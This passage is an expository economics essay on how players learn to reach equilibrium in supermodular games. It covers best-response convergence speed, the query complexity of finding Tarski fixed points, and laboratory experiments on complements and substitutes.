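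In some games, vanishing external regret is enough. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two firms' prices and 4 in the price game. If each firm had charged 4 instead, against the same price from its rival, their combined gain would have been

2(d₁² − d₁d₂ + d₂²),

which is positive unless both prices were already 4. If neither firm has external regret in the limit, the average of this gain must vanish, so prices must be close to 4 in almost all periods.

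Particular rules may also do better than their regret guarantee implies. Multiplicative weights is a common rule with vanishing external regret. It gives each strategy a probability that depends exponentially on the strategy's total past payoff. In a finite game, the total payoff of a strictly dominated strategy falls further behind in every period, so its probability vanishes. Strategies that become dominated only once it is gone then start to fall behind too. The rule therefore converges to the equilibrium in the example above, for the same reason that fictitious play does.

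### Players who look ahead

All these results assume that players don't try to influence one another's future choices. Fudenberg and Kreps use the following game to show why this assumption matters. The strategy names here reflect an order that makes the game supermodular.

| | Player 2: low | Player 2: high |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: low | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Player 1: high | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Low is strictly dominant for player 1, and the only equilibrium is (low, low). But if player 2 uses fictitious play and player 1 always chooses high, player 2 eventually expects this and chooses high too. Player 1 then gets 3 in each period instead of 2. If she is patient, she does better by always choosing high, but this violates A6 because high is strictly dominated.

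The same is true in the price game. If firm 2 always responds optimally to firm 1's last price, firm 1 does best in the long run by charging about 4.29. Firm 2 then charges about 4.07, and firm 1 earns about 32.14 instead of 32.

A player may even do this by accident. In the game above, suppose player 1 knows nothing about the payoffs and tries each strategy for 100 periods, while player 2 responds to her previous choice. She will find that her payoff averages about 3 from high and about 2 from low, and may settle on high. If she had tried high for one period at a time while player 2 kept choosing low, she would have found that high gave her a lower payoff than low. Friedman and Shenker, in *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*, warn that when players have little information and revise at very different times, the outcome may lie outside even the set of serially undominated strategies.

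When both players condition their choices on past play, they are playing a repeated game. A strategy is then a plan for every possible history, and the repeated game can have many equilibria even if the one-period game has only one. For example, the two firms can agree to charge 6 each until someone deviates, and 4 forever after that. Each firm earns 36 per period if both comply, while a firm that deviates earns 40.5 once and 32 per period afterwards. The agreement therefore holds if firms value the next period's profit at more than about 53% of this period's. In the one-period game, the first round of elimination rules out a price of 6.

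Fudenberg and Kreps acknowledge that it is awkward to assume that players meet often enough to learn but ignore their influence on one another. They find the assumption more convincing in large populations. If there are 5,000 potential players for each role and they are matched at random, a player can learn from many encounters but has little reason to try to influence an opponent she probably won't meet again.

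## How many rounds does convergence take?

Convergence to a unique equilibrium can take a few rounds or millions, since Milgrom and Roberts's theorem doesn't limit how long it takes. When payoffs are smooth, convergence usually slows as players respond more strongly to one another, well before the equilibrium stops being unique. An analyst who can ask for best responses to any strategies can often find the equilibrium much faster than the players do. But results from October 2026 show that no method is fast in every supermodular game, even when the equilibrium is unique.

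### The slope of the best response

Suppose each of two firms responds to a rival's price of p by charging 4 + s(p − 4), where s is between 0 and 1. The equilibrium price is 4 for any such slope s. If a firm's error is the distance between its price and 4, then its next error is s times its rival's current error. When both firms revise in every round, the larger of their two errors is therefore multiplied by s each time. In the price game, s is 1/4, so the larger error falls to a quarter of its size each round.

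After k rounds the error is sᵏ times its original size. Reducing it a hundredfold takes at least log 100 / log(1/s) rounds.

| Slope | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold | Rounds to cut it a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1,375 |

If the firms revise their prices once a month, getting 100 times closer to equilibrium takes four months with a slope of 0.25 and 38 years with a slope of 0.99. The equilibrium is unique in both cases, and uniqueness fails only when the slope reaches 1, where every common price is an equilibrium. For a slope s close to 1, the number of rounds is about 4.6/(1 − s), so it doubles each time 1 − s halves.

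Firms may also stop adjusting before they reach equilibrium. When both prices are 1 above equilibrium and the best-response slope is 0.99, each firm's price is only 0.01 above its best response. If profit is as curved as in the price game, correcting this would raise the firm's profit by 0.0002. Firms that ignore gains this small stay far from equilibrium.

With more players and linear best responses, each round eventually multiplies the error by the spectral radius. In the example of the player with four friends, the spectral radius is 0.6, so the error falls a hundredfold in about ten rounds. Convergence takes fewer individual revisions when players take turns, because each responds to strategies that the others have already updated. If two firms start with equal errors and the slope is 0.9, both errors fall a hundredfold after 45 individual price changes when the firms alternate, compared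 with 88 when they revise together.

Long memories, by contrast, slow convergence. In fictitious play, each new price moves the average of past prices less than the one before, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^(1−s), where t is the number of periods. With a slope of 0.25, prices get a hundred times closer to equilibrium in about 85 periods. With a slope of 0.9, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ periods.

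### When the error doesn't shrink by a constant factor

Convergence can be slower still when best responses aren't linear. Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and each player's best response to the other's choice y is y/(1 + y). The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Players who start at 1 move to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so they need 99 rounds to cut the error a hundredfold and 999,999 to cut it a millionfold. Convergence isn't geometric because the slope of the best response equals 1 at the equilibrium, even though it is below 1 everywhere else.

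Convergence is slow when the best response is close to what players are already doing, because each revision is then small. A steep best response alone doesn't make it slow. In the earlier game with choices limited to 10, the slope is 1.5, but players who start at 0 reach the equilibrium in five rounds.

The same thing happens in finite games. Suppose two players each choose a whole number from 0 to N, and each wants to choose one less than the other, or 0 if the other chooses 0. A player's payoff is minus the squared distance from this target. The target never falls when the other player's number rises, so the game is supermodular. If either player chose a positive number in equilibrium, each number would have to be one less than the other, which is impossible, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

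If both players start at N, they go down by one each round and reach the equilibrium after N rounds. Elimination also takes N rounds, because each round removes only the highest remaining number. When N is a million, players need a million rounds of experience, or a million layers of reasoning about each other's rationality.

### Binary search

An analyst who can ask either player for a best response can find this equilibrium much faster. Let F(x) be player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x. Here, F(x) = max(x − 2, 0). Player 1's equilibrium strategy is a fixed point of F. The analyst first calculates F at the midpoint, m. If F(m) is below m, then F maps every number from 0 to F(m) into that range, because F is nondecreasing. By Tarski's theorem, the range contains a fixed point, so she can ignore everything above F(m). If F(m) is above m, she can ignore everything below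 F(m) for the same reason.

Each step discards at least half of the remaining numbers, so about log₂ N steps are enough. For a million strategies, that is about 20 steps, each with two best responses. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proves that this method works in every two-player supermodular game in which at least one player's strategy is a single number from a finite range.

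Binary search finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the smallest or largest. Finding one of those can take about N queries even in one dimension. For example, suppose a function sends each number below N either to itself or to the next number up, and sends N to itself. Then N is the smallest fixed point only if every lower number moves up, and confirming this requires checking all of them. If the equilibrium is unique, binary search is enough, because the equilibrium it finds is both the smallest and the largest.

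### Equilibria as fixed points on a grid

Computer scientists have studied how far this approach extends to games with more players or more complicated strategies. In their black-box model, a strategy profile is a point on a grid with k coordinates, each a whole number from 1 to n. Each query evaluates an unknown nondecreasing function f at one point x and returns the whole vector f(x). A method is measured by the number of queries it needs to find a fixed point in the worst case, and calculations between queries are not counted.

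The number n measures precision. If the firms in the price game want to know the equilibrium to six digits, n is about a million. A good method should therefore need a number of queries that depends on log n, the number of digits, and not on n itself. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

Any supermodular game on such a grid gives a function of this kind, since highest best responses never fall when strategies rise. Etessami and colleagues also prove the converse, by turning any nondecreasing f into a two-player supermodular game. Player 1 chooses a point x on the grid and player 2 chooses a point y. Their payoffs are

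−Σⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)² and −Σⱼ(fⱼ(x) − yⱼ)².

Player 1's best response is to copy y, and player 2's is to choose f(x), so the equilibria are exactly the profiles with x = y = f(x). The game is supermodular because f is nondecreasing. Finding a fixed point in k dimensions is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium between two firms that each set k prices.

One way to find a fixed point is ordinary best-response play from the bottom of the grid. Every query raises at least one coordinate until play reaches a fixed point, so the search takes at most (n − 1)k steps. In the worst case, the number of steps grows in proportion to nk.

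Recursive binary search, which Dang, Qi and Ye analysed, usually does much better. It fixes the last coordinate at its midpoint, finds a fixed point for the other coordinates, and then checks whether f moves the last coordinate up or down. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of queries by about log n, so the total is about (log n)ᵏ. With a million values per coordinate and four dimensions, the search takes about 160,000 queries instead of up to 4 million, ignoring constant factors.

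### Two, three and four dimensions

In two dimensions, Etessami and colleagues prove that any method, even a randomized one, needs at least a constant multiple of (log n)² queries in the worst case. Their hard functions have a hidden path that rises from the bottom corner of the grid to the top corner, with the fixed point on it. On the path, f moves each point along the path towards the fixed point. Everywhere else, f moves points diagonally towards the path, so a query there shows which side the path is on but nothing about where on the path the fixed point lies. A binary search along the path takes about log n steps, and finding the path at each step takes about log n queries.

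They conjectured that three dimensions would require (log n)³ queries and four would require (log n)⁴. Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani disproved this with a method that needs about (log n)² queries in three dimensions. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *The Mystery Deepens*, achieved the same in four dimensions. For a million values per coordinate, (log n)² is about 400.

These results cover up to five firms that each set one price. With five firms, the analyst can replace one firm's price with its best response to the other four prices, which leaves a nondecreasing function of four prices. Each evaluation of this function takes two queries.

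### More dimensions

Chen and Li asked in *Improved Upper Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2022) whether any fixed number of dimensions, "say, k = 100", requires (log n)³ queries. Several papers answered yes in October 2026. The most general answer is from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*. For k of at least 3, they prove that the number of queries needed in the worst case is

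- at most about 5ᵏ(log n)^⌈log k⌉, and
- at least about (log n)^(½⌈log k⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The exponent of log n therefore grows like log k, so doubling the number of dimensions adds only about one to it. Earlier methods had exponents that grew in proportion to k. The new method is faster because each level of its recursion roughly halves the number of dimensions, whereas recursive binary search removes one at a time. The lower bound rules out any method, random or not, whose number of queries is polynomial in both k and log n.

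Other papers from the same month improved the lower bound. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points*, showed that (log n)³ queries are necessary in eight or more dimensions, even for a quantum computer. They also showed that if k is larger than some fixed power of n, the number of queries must grow like a power of n. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, proved that (log n)³ queries are already necessary in six dimensions for methods that don't use randomness. He mentions that several of the earlier lower bounds had AI-assisted proofs. The next table gives the exponent of log n for methods that don't use randomness.

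| Dimensions | Recursive binary search | Best method before October 2026 | Best method since | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 7 | 5 |

In five dimensions, it is still unknown whether the exponent is 2 or 3. The table also leaves out the factor 5ᵏ, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁹ when k is 100. The result for the new method therefore describes how the work grows with n, but nobody could run the method in 100 dimensions.

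The lower bounds also apply to players who base their choices only on the best responses to the profiles they have played, because each round gives them the same information as one query. No learning rule of this kind can guarantee reaching an equilibrium in fewer rounds than the lower bound.

### Why a promise of uniqueness doesn't help

Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2023) prove in *Reducing Tarski to Unique Tarski (In the Black-Box Model)* that finding an equilibrium takes exactly the same number of queries in the worst case whether or not the analyst knows in advance that there is only one.

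Their proof adapts any method that relies on uniqueness to functions with several fixed points, by changing some of the answers the method receives. Suppose f has fixed points at 2 and 9 on the numbers from 1 to 10, and moves 5 up to 6 and 3 down to 2. If the method queries 5, the answer is "up", so a unique fixed point would have to be above 5. If it then queries 3, the true answer is "down", which implies a fixed point below 3 and so contradicts uniqueness. Chen, Li and Yannakakis therefore replace "down" with "up". The answers are then consistent with a single fixed point, and the method finds the one at 9.

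Choosing the false answers is much harder in several dimensions. They must always be consistent with some nondecreasing function that has a unique fixed point, and any fixed point the method finds must also be a fixed point of the true function. Chen, Li and Yannakakis show that both conditions can always be met. The result holds even under the stronger promise that, whichever coordinates the analyst holds constant, the others have only one fixed point.

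### Hiding one search inside another

The October 2026 lower bounds hold for functions with a unique fixed point. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this with a construction that turns hard functions in d dimensions into harder ones in 4d + 1 dimensions.

Liu and Wang begin with the problem of finding a hidden number J between 1 and M − 1. Each i from 1 to M has a sign, which is plus if i is at most J and minus if i is greater. If the signs could be read directly, finding J would require reading about log M of them. Liu and Wang hide each sign at the unique fixed point of a separate d-dimensional function, so that only a query at this point reveals it. If finding one fixed point takes h queries, finding J takes at least about h log M queries. They prove that switching back and forth between the functions doesn't reduce this number.

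Liu and Wang next combine everything into one nondecreasing function, in which a plus can't lie below a minus. To satisfy this constraint, they pair each function with its mirror image. In one dimension with n = 10, a fixed point at 3 becomes (3, 8) and one at 7 becomes (7, 4). The coordinates always add up to 11, so no possible fixed point is above another. Points with a lower sum can all have a minus and points with a higher sum a plus, so the sign at the fixed point can be either.

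Each mirrored pair has 2d coordinates. The combined function has room for two neighbouring pairs, i and i + 1, plus one more coordinate that determines which neighbours are active. At their fixed points, this last coordinate moves up if both signs are plus and down if both are minus. It stays where it is only if the first sign is plus and the second is minus, which happens only when i = J. The combined function therefore has exactly one fixed point, and finding it reveals J. (Each pair of neighbours has three positions on the last coordinate, so that the movement changes gradually enough for the function to remain nondecreasing.)

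Each query to the combined function requires at most four queries to the original functions. If M equals n, the side of the grid grows from n to n², which only doubles its logarithm, while the number of queries grows by a factor of about log n. Starting from the (log n)² bound in two dimensions, the construction gives bounds of (log n)³ in nine dimensions, (log n)⁴ in 37 and (log n)⁵ in 149. Etessami and colleagues' method turns each function into a supermodular game with one pure equilibrium, so these games are all dominance solvable, but finding their equilibria takes many queries.

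### Running time and ordinary games

A method that needs few queries may still be slow, because choosing each query can take a long time. Etessami and colleagues point out that Chen, Li and Yannakakis's reduction keeps track of an exponential amount of information between queries. The reduction therefore leaves open whether a promise of uniqueness can shorten the running time.

Conversely, a lower bound on queries doesn't rule out a fast program. If best responses come from a known formula, a program could analyse the formula instead of just evaluating it. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unlikely to help enough. It proves that, for functions given as Boolean circuits, no program can find a fixed point in time polynomial in the circuit's size if any of several assumptions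 from cryptography and complexity theory is true. Under the strongest of these assumptions, the running time must grow roughly as fast as the query lower bounds. An AI model, ChatGPT 6-Astra, found a complicated first version of the central argument, which Batziou and colleagues simplified and extended.

The hard functions in these proofs are designed so that queries reveal as little as possible, and their best responses jump in ways that few economic models would produce. In many economic models, the condition that makes the equilibrium unique also makes it easy to find. A dominant diagonal, for example, makes the joint best-response function a contraction. Etessami and colleagues cite another result by Chen, Li and Yannakakis, that about k log(1/ε) queries are enough to find a point that a contraction moves by at most ε in any coordinate. This bound avoids the growing exponent of log n,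 even if the contraction is very weak.

When the contraction is strong, ordinary best-response play also converges quickly, regardless of the number of players. Suppose a hundred firms each set one price, and each raises its price by a quarter of any common increase in the others' prices. Four rounds of simultaneous revision then cut the largest error at least a hundredfold, as they would with two firms.

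## Do people in laboratory experiments converge as the theory predicts?

People in experiments usually move towards the equilibrium of a supermodular game, but many haven't reached it when the experiment ends. They converge about as well in games that are almost supermodular. Convergence can be much slower under strong complementarity than under equally strong substitutability. These results are consistent with Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, which doesn't limit how long convergence takes. But few subjects seem to find an equilibrium by eliminating dominated strategies in their heads, and some may learn in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

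### A game with an adjustable slope

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, studied a game in which a single parameter, β, determines whether strategies are complements. Player 1 could be a factory owner whose output x harms player 2. Each player first announces a price, a whole number from 0 to 40. Player 1 then sees player 2's price and chooses x. She pays a tax of p₂ per unit, and player 2 receives compensation of p₁ per unit. Apart from a fixed payment to player 1, their payoffs in points are

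- 24x − x²/80 − p₂x − α(p₁ − p₂)² for player 1;
- p₁x − x²/40 − β(p₁ − p₂)² for player 2.

The last term in each payoff is a fine for announcing different prices. Player 1's own price affects only her fine, so she does best to match p₂. If she then chooses her most profitable output, 40(24 − p₂), player 2's best response is

p₂ = 16 + (p₁ − 16)(β − 20)/(β + 40).

Both players therefore announce 16 in equilibrium, whatever the value of β. The slope of player 2's best response is −1/2 when β is 0, about −0.03 when β is 18, zero when β is 20 and 1/4 when β is 40. The game is supermodular if β is at least 20.

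Chen and Gazzale treat this equilibrium as unique, but the limits on output, which can't be negative or exceed 500, create others. If β is 20 and both players announce 40, player 1 produces nothing and player 2 gets 0. Any other price would give player 2 less (a price of 16, for example, would give −1,280), so (40, 40) is also an equilibrium. So is (0, 0). The theorem therefore doesn't strictly guarantee convergence to 16. The extra equilibria probably had little influence, though, because 16 is player 2's best response to every price from 4 to 37.

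The experiment had 324 subjects, all students at the University of Michigan, in 27 sessions of 60 rounds. Each session had six players in each role, and new random pairs formed every round, so subjects had little reason to try to influence a particular partner. Every subject knew both payoff functions. The table shows how often subjects chose the equilibrium price, or a price within 1 of it, in the last 20 rounds.

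| α | β | Player 1 chose 16 | Player 2 chose 16 | Player 1 chose 15–17 | Player 2 chose 15–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 18 | 13% | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| 10 | 20 | 13% | 28% | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 25% | 28% | 48% | 58% |
| 20 | 40 | 22% | 32% | 44% | 65% |

With α at 20, raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased the share of both players who chose exactly 16. Raising it further, from 18 to 20 or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference, so a β close to the threshold was enough to produce the increase.

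The best-response slopes help explain why. When β is 18, player 2's best response hardly depends on player 1's price, so crossing the threshold barely changes anyone's incentives. The main comparison is between a slope of −1/2 and slopes near zero, and the experiment doesn't test strong complementarity. Best-response dynamics don't predict a lasting difference either. Chen and Gazzale prove that a continuous-time version converges to 16 for every β in the experiment, if we ignore the limits on prices and output.

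Player 2 also loses more points for a mistake when β is higher. Missing her best response by 1 loses her 40 points when β is 0 and 60 when β is 20. Chen and Gazzale considered another explanation, that larger fines simply made matching the other player's price more salient. But a model in which player 2 responds to the price she expects predicted her choices better than one in which she matches it. After they controlled for the points she would lose by matching, β had no further significant effect on how often she matched.

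The results also suggest that subjects didn't reason by dominance. When β is 20, player 2 can choose 16 without predicting anything, except at extreme prices. Yet nearly half of all subjects announced 20 in the first round, and fewer than a tenth announced 15, 16 or 17. Even after 40 rounds, player 2 chose 16 only about a quarter of the time. But this is weak evidence about her ability to reason, because missing by 1 cost her only 1.4 cents.

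### Would more rounds have helped?

Chen and Gazzale used simulations to study longer play. They fitted three learning models to some of the sessions and tested them on the rest. In the most accurate model, a player estimates what each price earns and updates these estimates using her own payoffs. Random shocks to the estimates lead her to try different prices. The next table shows the share of simulated players within 1 of equilibrium at round 500.

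| α | β | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 22% | 23% |
| 20 | 0 | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 18 | 71% | 87% |
| 10 | 20 | 58% | 86% |
| 20 | 20 | 66% | 83% |
| 20 | 40 | 70% | 93% |

The version just below the threshold still did as well as the supermodular versions. Most of the improvement came in the first 200 rounds, and exact equilibrium play stayed below 45% in every version. These figures are based on the assumption that people would keep learning as they did near the end of the experiment, with shocks that gradually fade.

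Whether the equilibrium is unique also matters in the laboratory. Chen and Gazzale cite a 1998 experiment by Cox and Walker on Cournot duopoly, which is supermodular if we reverse the order of one firm's strategies. In one version, best responses converge to a single equilibrium, and subjects played it after a few periods. The other version has three equilibria, an unstable one where both firms produce and two at the limits of the strategy sets, and subjects didn't settle on any of them.

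### Paying for a public good

In a Lindahl mechanism, participants send messages that determine how much of a public good a group receives and what each member pays. In equilibrium, the quantity is efficient, and each member pays a price per unit equal to the value she places on one more unit. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, compared designs by Yan Chen, Kim and Walker. Chen's design is supermodular for suitable parameters. Kim's is stable under best responses in this experiment, but Walker's isn't.

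Each group of three students used one mechanism for 40 rounds, with nine groups for each design. Each student requested an amount between −5 and 15, and the sum of the requests determined the quantity. In Chen's and Kim's mechanisms, the students also predicted this sum and paid a penalty for errors. Students didn't know what the good was worth to the others in their group, so they couldn't have eliminated the others' dominated strategies. The experiment therefore tests learning rather than reasoning. The table gives averages for the last ten rounds.

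| | Chen | Kim | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of each request from equilibrium | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Distance of the quantity from its efficient level, 9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Benefit from the good, net of its cost (maximum 243) | 189 | 186 | 100 |
| Gap between taxes and the cost of the good | 947 | 43 | 0 |
| Participants worse off than without the good | 43% | 6% | 28% |

Requests came closest to equilibrium in Chen's supermodular mechanism, but stopped getting closer after about ten rounds. If subjects had best-responded perfectly, the errors would have shrunk about a hundredfold in 16 rounds, since the spectral radius is about 0.74 with these parameters. Because of the remaining errors, the penalties that make the game supermodular produced budget surpluses and deficits averaging about five times the benefit from the good. Van Essen and colleagues therefore prefer Kim's mechanism.

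They also tested Chen's mechanism with the smallest parameters that keep this game supermodular. The spectral radius is only 1/4, so best responses should converge faster. But requests in the last ten rounds were 2.6 away from equilibrium on average, compared with 1.5 in the original version. Weaker incentives may explain this. A request that misses the best response by 1 costs 4.5 experimental dollars in the new version and 9.5 in the original. This difference doesn't matter in theories of best-response play, where players correct every mistake, however little it costs.

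Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, argue that designers should aim for contraction instead of supermodularity. Their study is theoretical but draws on several experiments with another public-goods mechanism, by Groves and Ledyard, which fines participants for disagreeing. With the payoffs in those experiments, best responses are a contraction when the punishment parameter is at least 30, and the game is supermodular when it is at least 80. Subjects didn't converge when the parameter was 1, but they converged very slowly at 10 and quickly from 30 upwards. So convergence didn't require supermodularity here either. Convergence was generally faster at higher values, but higher values also mean larger fines, so complementarity may not be the cause.

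### Complements and substitutes with the same equilibrium

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) separated the effect of the direction of best responses from these other influences. Groups of four students chose prices from 1 to 30, and each student's payoff depended on her own price and the average price of the other three. Best responses rose with this average in one treatment and fell at the same rate in the other. Both treatments had the same equilibrium, the same equilibrium payoffs and the same payoff lost from a given mistake.

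After 15 rounds, the experimenters announced a change in payoffs, described as a cut in the money supply, that halved the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. The groups then played another 15 rounds. Anyone who expected the others to adjust at once had reason to do the same.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 9 |
| Average price in the first round after the change, relative to equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
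| Average expectation in that round, relative to equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Exact equilibrium prices in the first two rounds after the change | 23% | 67% |
| Rounds in which average prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

By the third round after the change, 92% of subjects with substitutes chose exactly the equilibrium price. Subjects with complements reached a similar level only in the last three rounds. Their average price converged to the equilibrium, as the theorem predicts, but took about 12 of the 15 rounds after the change to do so.

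Subjects stated what they expected the others to charge, so Fehr and Tyran could separate poor forecasts from poor responses. In both treatments, average prices were close to the best responses to the stated expectations. The treatments differed because expectations fell much more slowly with complements.

### Why one slow player holds back the others

Suppose the equilibrium price falls from 8 to 4, and a player's best response is 4 + s(m − 4), where m is the average price she expects from the others. If she expects them to stay at 8, she should charge 7.6 when s is 0.9 (complements), but only 0.4 when s is −0.9 (substitutes). So with complements, a player who expects the others to adjust slowly has good reason to adjust slowly too. If everyone expects the others to stay at 8, they all charge 7.6, which is close to what they expected. With substitutes, they all charge 0.4 and immediately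 see that they were wrong.

The same logic applies to players who understand the game perfectly. Suppose a quarter of a large group keeps charging 8, and the rest know this and best-respond. With s at 0.9, the well-informed players charge about 6.8, so the average price falls only to about 7.1. With s at −0.9, they charge about 3.5, and the average falls to about 4.6. The well-informed players amplify the slow players' influence under complementarity and offset most of it under substitutability. Haltiwanger and Waldman developed this argument in the 1980s, and it inspired Fehr and Tyran's design.

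The speed of convergence also depends on how players form expectations. If everyone expects the last average price to continue, errors shrink by a tenth per round whether s is 0.9 (complements) or −0.9 (substitutes). If each player instead moves her expectation only halfway towards the latest average, the error in expectations is multiplied by (1 + s)/2 each round, which is 0.95 with complements and 0.05 with substitutes. Cutting the error a hundredfold then takes 90 rounds with complements and two with substitutes. Both processes converge, which is consistent with the theorem.

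Fehr and Tyran found that the treatment also affected how well subjects reasoned. After the change, 49% of those with substitutes had rational expectations, compared with 26% of those with complements. They suggest that when the best response is to do the opposite of what others do, a naive forecast costs more and is easier to recognize as a mistake. They attribute the initial lag partly to anchoring on the old price and partly to money illusion, since the payoff tables in the main treatments didn't adjust for the price level.

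Fehr and Tyran also made sure that no outcome was better for the group than the equilibrium. In their pilot experiments, subjects could all gain by keeping prices high, and their attempts to do so greatly slowed adjustment. The price game from earlier sections has the same feature, since both firms earn more at (6, 6) than at (4, 4). Subjects who played it repeatedly with the same partner might therefore keep their prices above 4 even if they learned quickly. Complementarity may make this more likely, since Potters and Suetens (2009) found significantly more cooperation in duopoly games with complements than in those with substitutes.

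### Forecasting a market price

In an experiment by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, 78 participants predicted prices in 13 markets of six people each and earned more for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts determined the price. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, gives the two rules, to which the experimenters added small random shocks:

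- positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast);
- negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast).

The equilibrium price is 60 under both positive and negative feedback. Positive feedback makes forecasts complements, because each participant wants to predict a higher price when the others do, as in a speculative asset market. Negative feedback makes forecasts substitutes, as in the earlier example of farmers deciding how much to grow.

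*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009) reports that prices quickly converged to equilibrium with negative feedback but tended to fluctuate widely with positive feedback. These fluctuations are harder to reconcile with the theory than Fehr and Tyran's slow but steady convergence, because adaptive players should get closer to the equilibrium price of 60 over time.

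One possible explanation is that participants extrapolated trends. Suppose nobody has recently forecast more than 63. Then, without shocks, the price can't exceed about 62.9, so a forecast of 65 isn't a best response to anything in recent play. A participant who predicts 65 because prices have been rising isn't adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. If enough others do the same, the price rises and the trend appears to continue. Participants didn't know the price rules, so they couldn't have calculated that the trend had to end.

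### How many steps do people reason?

One-shot games give players no chance to learn, so they are a better test of reasoning. In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game (1995), players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins a prize. With two thirds, the target can't exceed 66.7, so there is no point in guessing higher. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on, until only 0 is left. But many of Nagel's subjects initially guessed about 33 or 22, and hardly anyone guessed 0.

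These guesses suggest one or two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50, since 33 is two thirds of 50 and 22 is two thirds of 33. A guess of 33 survives two rounds of elimination, but a player can also reach it just by assuming that the others guess at random, so these guesses don't show that subjects reasoned by elimination.

Nagel's game isn't supermodular, because the winner takes the whole prize. With two players, the lower number always wins. If her opponent guesses 10, a player who raises her guess from 20 to 30 loses nothing, since she wouldn't have won anyway. If her opponent guesses 25, the same change loses her the prize. Her gain from guessing higher therefore falls when her opponent's guess rises from 10 to 25. The game would be supermodular if payoffs depended instead on the squared distance from the target. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki,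 Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies that made payoffs depend on this distance and found similar behaviour, so Nagel's evidence is probably still relevant.

*Guessing with negative feedback* (Sutan and Willinger, 2009) compares a guessing game with complements to one with substitutes. Participants played in groups of eight, and the player whose guess was closest to a target won. If m is the average guess of the other players, the target was ⅔(m + 30) in the game with complements and 100 − ⅔m in the game with substitutes. The equilibrium guess is 60 in both. Guesses were closer to 60 with substitutes, even though the estimated depth of reasoning was the same.

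To see how this can happen, suppose some players guess 50 on average, and others best respond to them. The second group guesses 53.3 with complements and 66.7 with substitutes, so it misses 60 by the same amount in both games. Now consider a player who thinks the others are split evenly between the two groups. With complements, both groups guess below 60, so she guesses 54.4. With substitutes, one group guesses below 60 and the other above, so their errors mostly cancel out and she guesses 61.1.

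Hanaki and colleagues tested this effect in groups of different sizes, with more than 1,000 subjects. The effect can't occur with two players, because whoever guesses closer to 60 wins in both games. If y₁ and y₂ are the players' guesses minus 60, player 1 wins with complements when (y₁ − ⅔y₂)² < (y₂ − ⅔y₁)², and with substitutes when (y₁ + ⅔y₂)² < (y₂ + ⅔y₁)². Both inequalities simplify to y₁² < y₂². Models of limited reasoning predict a difference between the games in groups of three or more, but Hanaki and colleagues found a significant one only in groups of at least five.

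Repetition doesn't always help people carry out long chains of elimination. Healy and Mathevet describe a 1996 experiment by Sefton and Yavas on a mechanism that Abreu and Matsushima designed to be dominance solvable. The subjects didn't move towards the equilibrium over 14 periods.
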